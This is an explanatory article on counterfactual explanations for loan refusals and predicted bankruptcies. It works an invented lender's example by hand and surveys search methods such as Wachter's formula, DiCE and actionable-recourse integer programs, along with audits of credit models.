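# Counterfactual Explanations for Refused Loans and Predicted Bankruptcies

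## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing how the case would have had to differ for the same decision-maker to decide otherwise. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that it would have lent to someone with the same file and an income $5,000 higher. In machine learning, where a program learns from past cases how to score new ones, researchers use the term for explanations of a single decision made with a model. According to *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), such models now automate financial decisions from consumer credit scoring and loan approval to forecasts of distress in institutions.

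### From a file to a decision

A lending model takes in numbers, called features, such as the borrower's income, debt and length of credit record. It combines them into a score, often an estimated chance that the borrower will default, and the lender compares the score with a threshold it has chosen. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) simulated such a lender using records from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and trained a model on 70% of them to estimate the chance of default from twelve features, including the loan amount, annual income and FICO score, a standard American credit rating. The simulated lender refused every loan in the remaining 30% with an estimated chance of default above 23%.

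The estimate is separate from the decision. A lender that charges high interest can afford to accept an applicant whom another lender would refuse on the same estimate. A counterfactual explanation concerns the decision, so it depends on the threshold as much as on the model.

Distress prediction, the forecasting of company and bank failures, works similarly but uses different inputs. An analyst calculates ratios from the firm's accounts, such as debt divided by total assets or profit divided by total assets. The model combines these ratios into an estimated chance that the firm will fail within a set period, and whoever uses the model flags firms whose estimate is above a threshold. A counterfactual explanation for a flagged firm might be that it would not have been flagged if its debts had been 60% of its assets instead of 75%.

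### An invented applicant

The following lender and applicant are fictional, and the formula is far simpler than a real lender's, so that a reader can check every step by hand. The lender computes

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.03 × card use

and approves anyone who scores at least 1. Income (per year) and savings are in thousands of dollars. Card use is the percentage of a $10,000 credit card limit that the applicant currently owes. The applicant earns $40,000, has $2,000 in savings and owes $8,000 on the card, which makes the three inputs 40, 2 and 80. The score is 2.0 + 0.2 − 2.4 = −0.2. The lender refuses, and the applicant is 1.2 short.

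Card use of 40% would close the gap exactly (40 points fewer, at 0.03 each), and so would savings of $14,000 or an income of $64,000. Combining an income of $44,000, savings of $6,000 and card use of 60% would also work, since 2.2 + 0.6 − 1.8 = 1.0. Each of these altered files is a counterfactual, and there are infinitely many more. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) separates the counterfactual, meaning the altered data, from the counterfactual explanation, meaning the plain sentence a person reads, such as "Had your card use been 40%, we would have approved your loan."

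### Explaining without opening the model

The idea in its present form comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were writing about European data protection law. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Their example is a person with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They took the "closest possible world" from philosophy, meaning the smallest change to the facts that brings about the wanted result, and turned it into a formula that balances closeness to the wanted score against distance from the person's real data.

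They wanted an explanation that would help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again. They argued that none of these requires the lender to disclose how its model works. Companies want to protect trade secrets and worry that applicants will game a published formula. Disclosure might not help the applicant much either, since a modern network can have more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds around seven items. A counterfactual avoids these problems because anyone who can submit files to the model can find one by changing an input, running the model again, and seeing whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers that propose such methods, lists this as one of their main advantages, because it works however complex the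 model is.

David Martens and Foster Provost developed a forerunner of counterfactual explanations in 2014. They explained a program's classification of a document by finding a set of words whose removal would change the classification. Wachter and colleagues thought the method was too closely tied to documents to generalise. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, call that a mistake and extend the method to credit.

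Counterfactual explanations can keep a model secret only up to a point. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant all three single changes: $24,000 more income, $12,000 more savings, or 40 points less card use. The applicant can work out that a dollar of savings counts for twice as much as a dollar of income, and can put card use on the same scale, which reveals the relative weights of the whole model. Real models are not this simple, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that a lender offering more explanations, and more varied ones, will eventually risk revealing its whole model.

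### Choosing among counterfactuals

A refusal has many counterfactuals, so researchers use criteria to compare them. The first is validity, which means that the model gives the wanted decision for the changed data. An income of $63,000 brings the invented applicant to 0.95, which is close to approval but still a refusal, so it is not a valid counterfactual. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports the validity of a whole method as the share of people for whom it finds a change that works.

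Proximity is how small the total change is, which can be judged only with a chosen distance measure. If the measure adds up the changes in the numbers the model receives, the savings route is closest for the invented applicant, with a change of 12 against 24 for income and 40 for card use. If it adds up dollars, the card route is closest by far, because 40 points of card use is only $4,000. Neither measure is wrong, but the dollar comparison is rough because a dollar of extra yearly income is not equivalent to a dollar of one-off repayment.

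Sparsity is how few features change. It trades off against proximity, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts earlier methods by which of the two they favour. Some keep the list of changed features short, while others allow a longer list as long as the overall change stays small. The invented applicant could cut card use by 40 points and change nothing else, or cut it by 20 points and raise income and savings by $4,000 each. Verma and colleagues lean towards short lists, arguing that people find shorter explanations easier to understand.

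A counterfactual is plausible if the changed data look like those of real cases. A person with no income, $34,000 in savings and an $8,000 card debt scores exactly 1 and gets the loan, but a lender will have few such people in its files, and a model's predictions for cases unlike any it was trained on deserve little trust. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure plausibility. *CEL* (2026), a software library for comparing methods, estimates how probable the changed data are under a statistical model of the real data. *Fair Recourse for All* instead trains a network to reconstruct ordinary cases and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of implausibility. The two sets of plausibility figures are therefore not comparable.

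The remaining conditions concern the person more than the data. A change is actionable if the person can alter the named features in the direction and by the amount given. People can reduce a debt, but they cannot lower their age or erase a past default, so inputs like these are called immutable features. How much people can change also varies. Ferrario and Loi (2020) point out in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that another $10,000 of income may be fairly easy for a wealthy applicant to obtain but daunting for a poor one.

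Feasibility is wider than actionability, because it also requires the changes to be consistent with one another and reachable together. A counterfactual that replaces a high school diploma with a master's degree but leaves the applicant's age the same is inconsistent, since the degree takes years. (Ferrario and Loi use "feasible" only for this kind of consistency and treat actionability as a further test.) The invented applicant would have to find $4,000 elsewhere to cut card use to 40% while keeping savings at $2,000. If the applicant uses the savings, card use falls to 60% and savings to nothing, and the score is 2.0 + 0 − 1.8 = 0.2, which is still a refusal.

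Finally, recourse is the person's ability to reverse the decision through actions open to them. A refusal can have a valid, close and sparse counterfactual and still leave the applicant without recourse, for example when the only change is to a salary that no employer would pay them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites the argument that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Verma and colleagues think the gap between counterfactuals and recourse has narrowed, because newer methods build actionability into the search. Counterfactuals from older methods, though, can offer no recourse at all.

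### One refusal in three forms

Lenders explained refusals long before 2017. In the United States, they send a notice with reason codes, a short list of the features that counted most against the applicant. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the federal rule on these notices, a lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who just passed. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

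Feature attribution, a more recent technique, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. The best-known version, SHAP, starts from a baseline such as the average applicant and substitutes the real applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It then averages these changes over every possible order (in practice, over a sample of orders). If the score is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and each feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average applicant earns $50,000, has $5,000 in savings and uses 50% of the card limit.

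| Feature | Applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 2.0 | 50 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Savings | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Card use | 80 | −2.4 | 50 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | 1.5 | −1.7 |

A notice with two reason codes would read "proportion of card limit in use; income". The attribution would be the last column, which gives −0.9 for card use, −0.5 for income and −0.3 for savings. The counterfactual explanation would be "Had your card use been 40%, we would have approved your loan."

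Only the last of these refers to the threshold. The attributions add up to −1.7, which is the distance from the average applicant, while the distance from approval is 1.2. They also don't show which changes would be enough for approval. Card use has by far the largest attribution, but average card use alone would bring the score only to 0.7, which is still a refusal. Average card use together with either average income or average savings would be enough. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.5, average card use alone would be enough, but the numbers in the last column would stay the same.

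Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this pattern in the Lending Club data. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in all four refusals they examined. They then listed every smallest set of features that would reverse each decision if the lender replaced the applicant's values with average ones. One refusal had six such sets and another had fifteen, and the two shared only one. For the second applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough. When the researchers made the threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant needed both. SHAP, applied to only those two features, still gave each a weight of 0.5. The refusals were simulated, since Lending Club had issued all the loans, but the argument is arithmetic and does not depend on whether they were real.

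The explanation also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. One refused loan was $16,122 too large when measured against the average borrower. Compared with approved applicants with similar files, the amount was ordinary, and the explanation was instead that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than expected. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that the comparison with the average borrower may be enough for a manager who wants to know why the system refused the loan, and that the comparison with similar approved applicants suits an applicant who wants advice.

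The counterfactual does not simply replace the older forms. Barocas and colleagues see reason codes as a justification, which tells people what the lender held against them, and counterfactuals as guidance for next time. Someone who receives only the guidance can miss the justification. If the invented lender writes "Had your savings been $14,000, we would have approved your loan", the sentence is true, but the applicant never learns that the card debt lost them more points than anything else.

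### Who reads them

Counterfactual explanations are useful to people seeking credit and to firms that a model predicts will fail. Such a firm, its lender or its supervisor may want to know which ratio put the firm over the model's threshold and by how much. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* that a rejected applicant usually asks about one outcome, whereas regulators want to know how the whole model works and who is accountable for it. A counterfactual for a single bank therefore gives a supervisor only part of what they need.

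For the invented applicant, the sentence about card use is correct. Whether it is worth sending depends on questions that the arithmetic doesn't settle. Can the applicant make the change, with $2,000 in the bank and $4,000 to find? Will the change still work later? Verma and colleagues note that the explanation assumes the model stays the same, and Ferrario and Loi reply that lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant who makes every suggested change may be refused again. Is it an honest description of the model to mention one feature and leave out the other two? Do people who read the sentence understand the decision better, or do better next time, than people who don't?

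## Searching for the smallest change

For the invented applicant, anyone can find a counterfactual by rearranging a sum. Most real models don't allow that, so a program has to search by trying out altered files. Wachter and colleagues gave this search its usual form in 2017. Their program looks for the altered file x′ that makes the following total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

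Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file x′, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The squared term penalizes missing that score, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two files, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. If λ is zero, only distance matters, and the best x′ is the unchanged file. As λ grows, larger changes become worthwhile if they bring the score closer to y′. The program therefore starts with a low λ, finds the best x′ and checks its score. If the score is still too far from y′, the program raises λ and searches again.

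Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the size of each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation measures how widely a feature varies among the people in the data. If five applicants have incomes of 30, 40, 50, 62 and 300, the middle income is 50, and the incomes differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 12 and 250. The middle value of those differences, 12, is the median absolute deviation. If the richest applicant earned 3,000 instead, the median absolute deviation would still be 12, while the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would rise more than tenfold.

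### The invented applicant's nearest approval

Suppose the deviations among the invented lender's applicants are 12 for income, 3 for savings and 25 for card use. The three single changes that lead to approval then compare as follows.

| Change | Distance in raw units | Distance in deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 64 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Savings from 2 to 14 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Card use from 80 to 40 | 40 | 1.6 |

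The savings route is still the shortest when measured in raw units, but the card route is the shortest in deviations. The "nearest" explanation therefore depends on the scale the modeller chose.

If the program aims for exactly y′ = 1, the search can stop just short of approval. When λ is below about 0.56, no change reduces the penalty for missing the target by more than it adds in distance from the real file, so the program returns the real file. At λ = 1 it lowers card use to 62.2%, for a score of 0.33. At λ = 10 card use is 42.2% and the score is 0.93, and at λ = 100 they are 40.2% and 0.993. The score never quite reaches 1, because close to the target any further change adds more distance than it removes in penalty. A program that tolerates a miss of 0.01 would stop at 40.2%, and an applicant told that this was enough would still be refused. Aiming slightly past the threshold avoids this.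 With a target of 1.05 and λ = 20, card use is 39.4% and the score is 1.02.

At every step the program changes only card use, because one deviation of card use (25 points) adds 0.75 to the score, while one of income adds 0.6 and one of savings adds 0.3. The distance is a plain sum of the changes, so these rates stay the same however far the applicant has already moved, and combining changes never helps. If the program squared each change before adding, small changes would add very little to the distance and large ones would add a lot. The nearest approval would then change all three features, with an income of $48,500, savings of $3,100 and card use of 57.8%. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared sum because it tends to give sparser explanations.

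In a model that is not a weighted sum, the most efficient feature to change can differ from one step of the search to the next. The search can also stop at a local minimum, where no small step improves the result but a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting files and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

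### How much the scale matters

Wachter and colleagues tried three distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages span only a few points, so even an impossible change in them counted as small. When the researchers adjusted for each feature's standard deviation, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the sum of changes, each measured in median absolute deviations, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

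The network took race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first returned fractions and negative numbers for it. The researchers then fixed race at each of the two values and kept the closer result. For both black students among the five they show, that result changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. Searches on credit data can also return impossible values. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, got a negative loan amount from a plain search on a German credit dataset, before they added limits on what could change.

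Dividing by the median absolute deviation prevents the worst of these answers, but the deviation measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how hard it is for one of them to change. If the invented lender began to attract wealthier customers and the deviation for savings rose from 3 to 10, the distance of the savings route would fall from 4 to 1.2, making it the nearest. The applicant would get different advice even though the applicant's file and the lender's formula had not changed. For a feature such as the number of past defaults, the deviation is zero if more than half of all applicants have none, and the modeller has to divide by something else. Wachter and colleagues offer their distance only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to each task.

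### A test on home-equity loans

Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues ran an early test on real credit files in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018). They used data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had released for a contest in explaining models. The data are anonymised applications by homeowners for a line of credit secured on their house. After removing duplicates and closely correlated features, the researchers had 9,870 applications with 22 features, and they describe 5,000 of the applications as accepted. According to *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), the task with these data is to predict whether the borrower will repay within two years. "Approved" in the experiment therefore refers to a model's prediction of repayment, not a bank's decision.

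Mc Grath and colleagues trained four models. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the invented lender's into a probability, and a support vector machine, another kind of weighted sum, were each right 73% of the time. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was right 74% of the time, and a neural network 71%. On these data, the hard-to-interpret models were at most one percentage point more accurate than the weighted sums.

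The search followed Wachter's formula. It started from a random record and raised λ in fixed steps until the score came within a set tolerance of the target. It used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs. The new element was a weight θ for each feature, which multiplies that feature's part of the distance, so the search favours changes to features with low weights. If the invented lender gave income a weight of 0.5 and left the others at 1, the distance for the income route would fall from 2 to 1, making it shorter than the card-use route.

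Mc Grath and colleagues set the weights in two ways. The first favoured features whose averages differ most between good and bad payers, relative to the spread within each group. For the second, they found the 20 approved cases most similar to the applicant and favoured the features that set those cases apart. They then generated counterfactuals for 5,000 applications and counted how many features each one changed.

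| Model | No weights | Weights from overall importance | Weights from similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

Weighting features by their overall importance shortened the explanations by 11.2% on average, with drops of nearly 20% for the two weighted-sum models, 6% for the neural network and almost nothing for gradient boosting. The choice of model affected length far more. An applicant would be told about one or two features with gradient boosting and about nine with the neural network, which was slightly less accurate. The researchers assumed that shorter explanations are easier to understand and left testing this with people to later work.

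The averages of 4.86 and 2.5 for the two weighted-sum models are odd, because the exact shortest route for such a model changes a single feature, as with card use above, unless that feature reaches a limit. They suggest that the search often stopped before finding the shortest route, or that the limits the researchers set by hand forced it to change more features. *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (2020) contains a similar case from the same data. With every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, Wachter's search moved the age of an applicant's oldest account from 0.427 to 0.426 and the age of the newest from 0.057 to 0.052. A competing method left both unchanged. Such small changes lengthen the explanation without giving the applicant any useful information.

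Mc Grath and colleagues also explained approvals. For each approved application, they searched for the smallest change that would bring it to the decision boundary, a probability of 0.5. One applicant would have been refused with revolving balances at 55% of their limits, instalment loans at 93% of the original amount and 68% of accounts carrying a balance. The researchers call this a safety margin, which could help a borrower who is considering more debt.

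The average applicant of the invented lender scores 1.5, which is 0.5 above the cutoff. The lender would still approve the loan if card use rose from 50% to 66%, or if income fell from $50,000 to $40,000. Both changes together would lower the score to 0.52, so a borrower who assumes that each change is safe regardless of the other could lose the loan.

### Several answers at once

A single nearest answer may be no use to the person who gets it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, together. It minimises

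(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is the average penalty, over the set, for missing the wanted decision y, and the second is the average distance from the real file. The last term rewards variety. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and the entry for each pair is 1/(1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), is near 0 when two of the counterfactuals are almost alike and near 1 when all are far apart. For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 minus the square of the entry for the pair. If the invented applicant receives "card use 40%" and "card use 39%", the determinant is about 0.03 (with distances in deviations, averaged over the three features). Replacing the second with "income $64,000" raises it to 0.79.

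DiCE also replaces Wachter's squared penalty. With a target probability of 1, that penalty keeps changing an application that has already won approval, and so asks for more change than the applicant needs. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero once the probability of approval reaches about 0.73. They fix λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 1 for everyone, because they think it questionable to explain different people's decisions with different settings. After the search, DiCE returns slightly changed features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the new decision holds. This removes some of the unnecessary changes that plain searches leave in.

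The researchers compared DiCE with simpler searches on 500 cases from each of four datasets, including loans from Lending Club. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers asked for ten. On Lending Club, restarting Wachter's search from random files was almost as reliable, but DiCE's answers differed from one another up to eleven times as much. They were also further from the applicant's real file, as one would expect when a search has to produce varied answers.

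Variety did not make the counterfactuals useful in one of Mothilal and colleagues' own examples. The model refused an applicant from New York with an income of $69,996, 26 years of credit history and a loan grade of D. All four counterfactuals changed the grade to A or B, but Lending Club assigns the grade, so the applicant can't change it directly. One also lowered the income by about $8,500, and another shortened the credit history to 23 years. Mothilal and colleagues expect the user or an expert to specify which features the program should not change.

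The researchers estimated how much a set of examples reveals about a model by training a simple program to stand in for a human reader. It guessed the decision for each of 1,000 random files near the applicant's by copying the decision of the closest example. They compared it with LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one case. With ten counterfactuals from Lending Club, 61% of the program's guesses of approval close to the applicant's file were right, against 19% for LIME. But the program missed so many approvals that LIME did better on a measure that combines wrong guesses of approval with missed approvals. Such a program is at best a rough substitute for experiments with people.

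### A genetic search and three experts

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations in Credit Scoring* (Dastile, Celik and Vandierendonck, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. The program starts with a set of altered files, keeps the fittest, combines pairs of them into new files, changes a few values at random and repeats. The method needs only the model's outputs. To keep explanations short, the researchers altered only the few features that correlated most strongly with default.

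They also reversed Wachter's problem. Their program looks for the file with the lowest predicted chance of default within a fixed distance, so it can go past the smallest sufficient change. With a limit of 2 deviations, such a search would have the invented applicant cut card use to 30%, for a score of 1.3, although 40% is enough. Dastile and colleagues say they follow Wachter's distance, but they divide by the mean absolute deviation instead of the median absolute deviation, and extreme values can distort the mean.

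They explained one refusal from the German data and one from a set of home-equity loans. An earlier genetic method, which they rebuilt for comparison, changed five features in the German case and eight in the home-equity case, while theirs changed two and three. The shorter lists were not necessarily better advice. In the German case, the program lowered a code for payment history by 3 and a code for account balance by 1, which would mean nothing to an applicant without the codebook. The search also allowed changes in the wrong direction. In the home-equity case, it lowered the debt-to-income ratio by 32 points but added one delinquent credit line and three serious negative entries to the applicant's credit record.

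To check the program's results, the researchers asked six credit-scoring specialists to write their own counterfactuals, and three agreed. All had more than seven years of experience in finance. Each chose features that seemed likely to matter, wrote a counterfactual and tested it online against the same models. Their answers were no more practical than the program's. One made the German applicant ten years younger. In the home-equity case, two changed only the age of the oldest credit line, adding 362 and 304 months, or about 30 and 25 years.

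Dastile and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.17 for the German case and 0.083 for the home-equity case, where 1 would mean that every expert had changed every feature the program changed. By that definition, the published lists of features give higher scores. In the German case the program changed two features, and three of the six possible matches with the three experts occurred, for a score of 0.5. In the home-equity case two of nine possible matches occurred, for a score of 0.22. The published scores can be reproduced only if possible matches are counted for every feature that the program or any expert named, which is six features in the first case and eight in the second. Changes in opposite directions also count as matches, as when one expert raised the code for account balance and the program lowered it.

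Both sets of scores are weak evidence about the method because they cover only two refusals and three experts. The experts also disagreed with one another, so there was no single expert answer to match. In *Rationalization of Deep Neural Networks in Credit Scoring*, the thesis that reprints the article, Dastile (2023) acknowledges that it did not assess how well the counterfactuals performed. *Counterfactual Explanations with Multiple Properties in Credit Scoring*, a follow-up by Dastile and Celik (2024), combines several requirements, including validity, sparsity and actionability, in one formula. According to Dastile, the follow-up found a trade-off between validity and sparsity.

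### Methods from 2025 and 2026

These experiments, from 2018 to 2022, are now mainly of historical interest, but the 2017 formula is still used. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adds a model of how features cause one another, but still raises a penalty weight step by step until the decision changes. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still scales numerical features by their median absolute deviation, and adds rules about which values cannot occur together.

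*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers use generic distances despite their known faults, and that such a distance may not match what the model treats as similar. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proposes replacing the common scale with weights that reflect how hard each user finds each change. If the invented applicant finds it three times as hard to pay down debt as to raise income by the same number of deviations, the distance of the card route grows from 1.6 to 4.8 and the income route, at 2, becomes the nearest.

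A new way of measuring distance can introduce new faults. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a distance based on the angle between two applicants' files, with adjustable weights. An angle ignores size, so two applicants whose figures are in the same proportions would count as identical even if one had twice the income, savings and debt of the other.

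*P$^2$CE* (2026) can return several counterfactuals instead of a single best one. It measures the average change, the largest single change and the number of features changed, and keeps every counterfactual that no other equals or beats on all three. For the invented applicant, it would keep card use of 40%. It would also keep an income of $51,000 with card use of 58%, because this changes two features but neither by as much as one deviation. It would discard the savings route, because the card route is shorter and also changes only one feature. The result still depends on the scale. In raw units, the method would keep the savings route and discard the card route.

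The scale also matters when researchers use distance to judge fairness. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* defines an applicant's effort as the smallest weighted change that leads to approval, and compares averages across groups. In mortgage data, refused women needed more effort on average than refused men, even when the model met the usual fairness tests. Penalizing this difference during training cut it by more than half and only modestly affected the model's predictions. Different weights could change the size of the gap, so choosing a scale also means judging who faces the greater burden.

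All these methods take the model as given, but *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model learns. During training, the method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals, compares them with real cases that have the wanted outcome, and penalises the model when the two look different. It also makes the model less sensitive to features that people can't change. In the paper's experiments, the implausibility of the resulting counterfactuals fell by 90% in the best case. When the search had to leave some features alone, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual shrank by 19% on average. A lender can use this method only while building or rebuilding a model.

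## Limiting the search to what an applicant can do

The searches in the previous section can return any file that the model approves, including one in which the applicant is ten years younger. If a lender discarded such answers afterwards, it might have none left, and it wouldn't know whether the search had missed a usable one. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) instead builds the applicant's limits into the search. Its method covers models that compute a weighted sum, such as logistic regression or the invented lender's formula. It finds the easiest change the applicant can make to be approved, or proves that there is none.

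### The action set

An action is a list of changes to a person's features, and the action set contains every action open to that person. The modeller defines the set with rules. Age can't change at all. Some features change in one direction only, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others have an upper or lower limit, or move in whole steps: someone with five credit cards can cut down to three, but not to half a card. The method then solves

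minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

where x is the person's file, a is the action, f is the model and A(x) is the action set.

Suppose that within a year the invented applicant can raise income from $40,000 to at most $44,000, raise savings from $2,000 to at most $5,000, and cut card use from 80% to no lower than 60%. The single changes from the first section, such as cutting card use to 40%, are now outside the action set.

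Ustun and colleagues measure the cost of changing a feature by the shift in the applicant's percentile. If 35% of a lender's applicants earn between $40,000 and $64,000, raising income from one figure to the other has a cost of 0.35. For audits of a whole model, they take the largest shift in any one feature as the cost of an action. If the lowest cost of a successful action is 0.25, then every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. For advice to individuals, they use a logarithmic cost that rises steeply near the top of the range. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people above the applicant, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it by only a tenth, so the first move has more than six times the cost.

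Percentiles don't depend on a feature's units but, like the median absolute deviation, they are a poor measure of how hard a change is to make. By default, the method treats a change of one percentile as equally hard in every feature, although an expert can adjust this.

### Proving that no action works

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, the modeller lists the allowed changes for each feature, such as lowering card use by 5, 10, 15 or 20 points, and gives each change a variable that is 1 if the program picks it and 0 otherwise. The program must pick exactly one option per feature (one option is no change), and the chosen changes must raise the score enough for approval. It looks for the combination that meets these conditions and is easiest for the applicant.

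A solver can avoid trying every combination by dividing them into groups, calculating the best result each group could contain, and dropping any group that can't reach approval or can't beat the easiest action found so far. If it drops every group without finding an action that reaches approval, it has proved that none exists. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that there was none.

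When the limits apply to each feature separately, anyone can check the proof by hand. Each feature adds its own points to the score, so the highest possible score comes from moving every feature as far as its limit allows in the direction that helps.

| Feature | Now | Points | Limit | Points | Looser limit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 2.0 | 44 | 2.2 | 44 | 2.2 |
| Savings | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
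| Card use | 80 | −2.4 | 60 | −1.8 | 55 | −1.65 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | 0.9 | | 1.05 |

With the first set of limits, no action can bring the score above 0.9, so the invented applicant has no recourse. If card use can fall to 55%, the best score is 1.05 and the applicant has recourse. Listing the changes in steps of five points doesn't weaken the proof, because the best score lies at the end of the range, which the list includes.

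A further rule can only remove actions from the set. The proof at 0.9 therefore still holds if the modeller adds that the savings and the card repayments must come out of the same pay rise. The good news at 1.05 is less secure. It requires $3,000 of new savings and $2,500 of repayments, which is more than the $4,000 rise in income even before tax. (The section "When the applicant acts on the advice" deals with such links between features.)

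The proof also depends on how far the modeller lets each feature change. Ustun and colleagues show that if feature values had no limits, a weighted sum would give everyone recourse as long as at least one feature could be changed. They therefore recommend loose limits, so that an audit doesn't report that an applicant has no recourse only because the modeller set the limits too tightly. Loose limits can produce absurd advice, such as raising income from $50,000 to $1 million, but this is easy to spot because the change is so large.

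### Two audits of credit models

Ustun and colleagues first audited models that predict whether a credit card holder will default on the next payment. The data covered 30,000 people and 16 features, and the researchers treated only education and the patterns of spending and payment as changeable. They trained nine logistic regression models that differed only in the strength of a penalty that makes a model use fewer features.

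The penalty had little effect on the error rate but a large one on recourse. Every refused person had recourse under a weak penalty, but under a stronger one some had none, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting.

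The program can also list several options for one person. After finding the easiest action, it rules out that combination of features and solves again, until no combination is left. One refused card holder had five options. Two of them were to pay $790 towards the most recent bill instead of nothing, or to have a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. A third was to pay $515 and have a zero balance in two months.

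The second audit looked at what happens when a lender has little data on young people. It used Give Me Some Credit, a public set of 150,000 borrowers' records for predicting financial distress within two years. The researchers trained one model on 112,500 of the records and another on the same records without the 14,380 borrowers under 35. They set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

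An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the problem, because the second model scored slightly higher on its own data. It scored 0.710 against 0.693 on a measure of how well a model ranks good payers above bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The advice for a 28-year-old shows how much the results depend on the action set. The first model's list had four options and the second model's had only one. But one of the changes on the first list was to make a payment 60 to 89 days late, when the borrower had no such late payments. The model had learned a positive weight for these late payments, and the researchers had allowed that feature to move in either direction. A rule against using the count of late payments as a route to approval would have removed the option.

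### Checking every file a person can reach

Adding up the best points an applicant could get can prove that they have no recourse only if the model is a weighted sum. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extend the check to any model whose features take discrete values, such as whole numbers or yes and no. They list every file that a person could reach, called the reachable set, and run the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it refuses all of them and the list is complete, the prediction is fixed. If it refuses all of them but the list is incomplete, the method gives no verdict.

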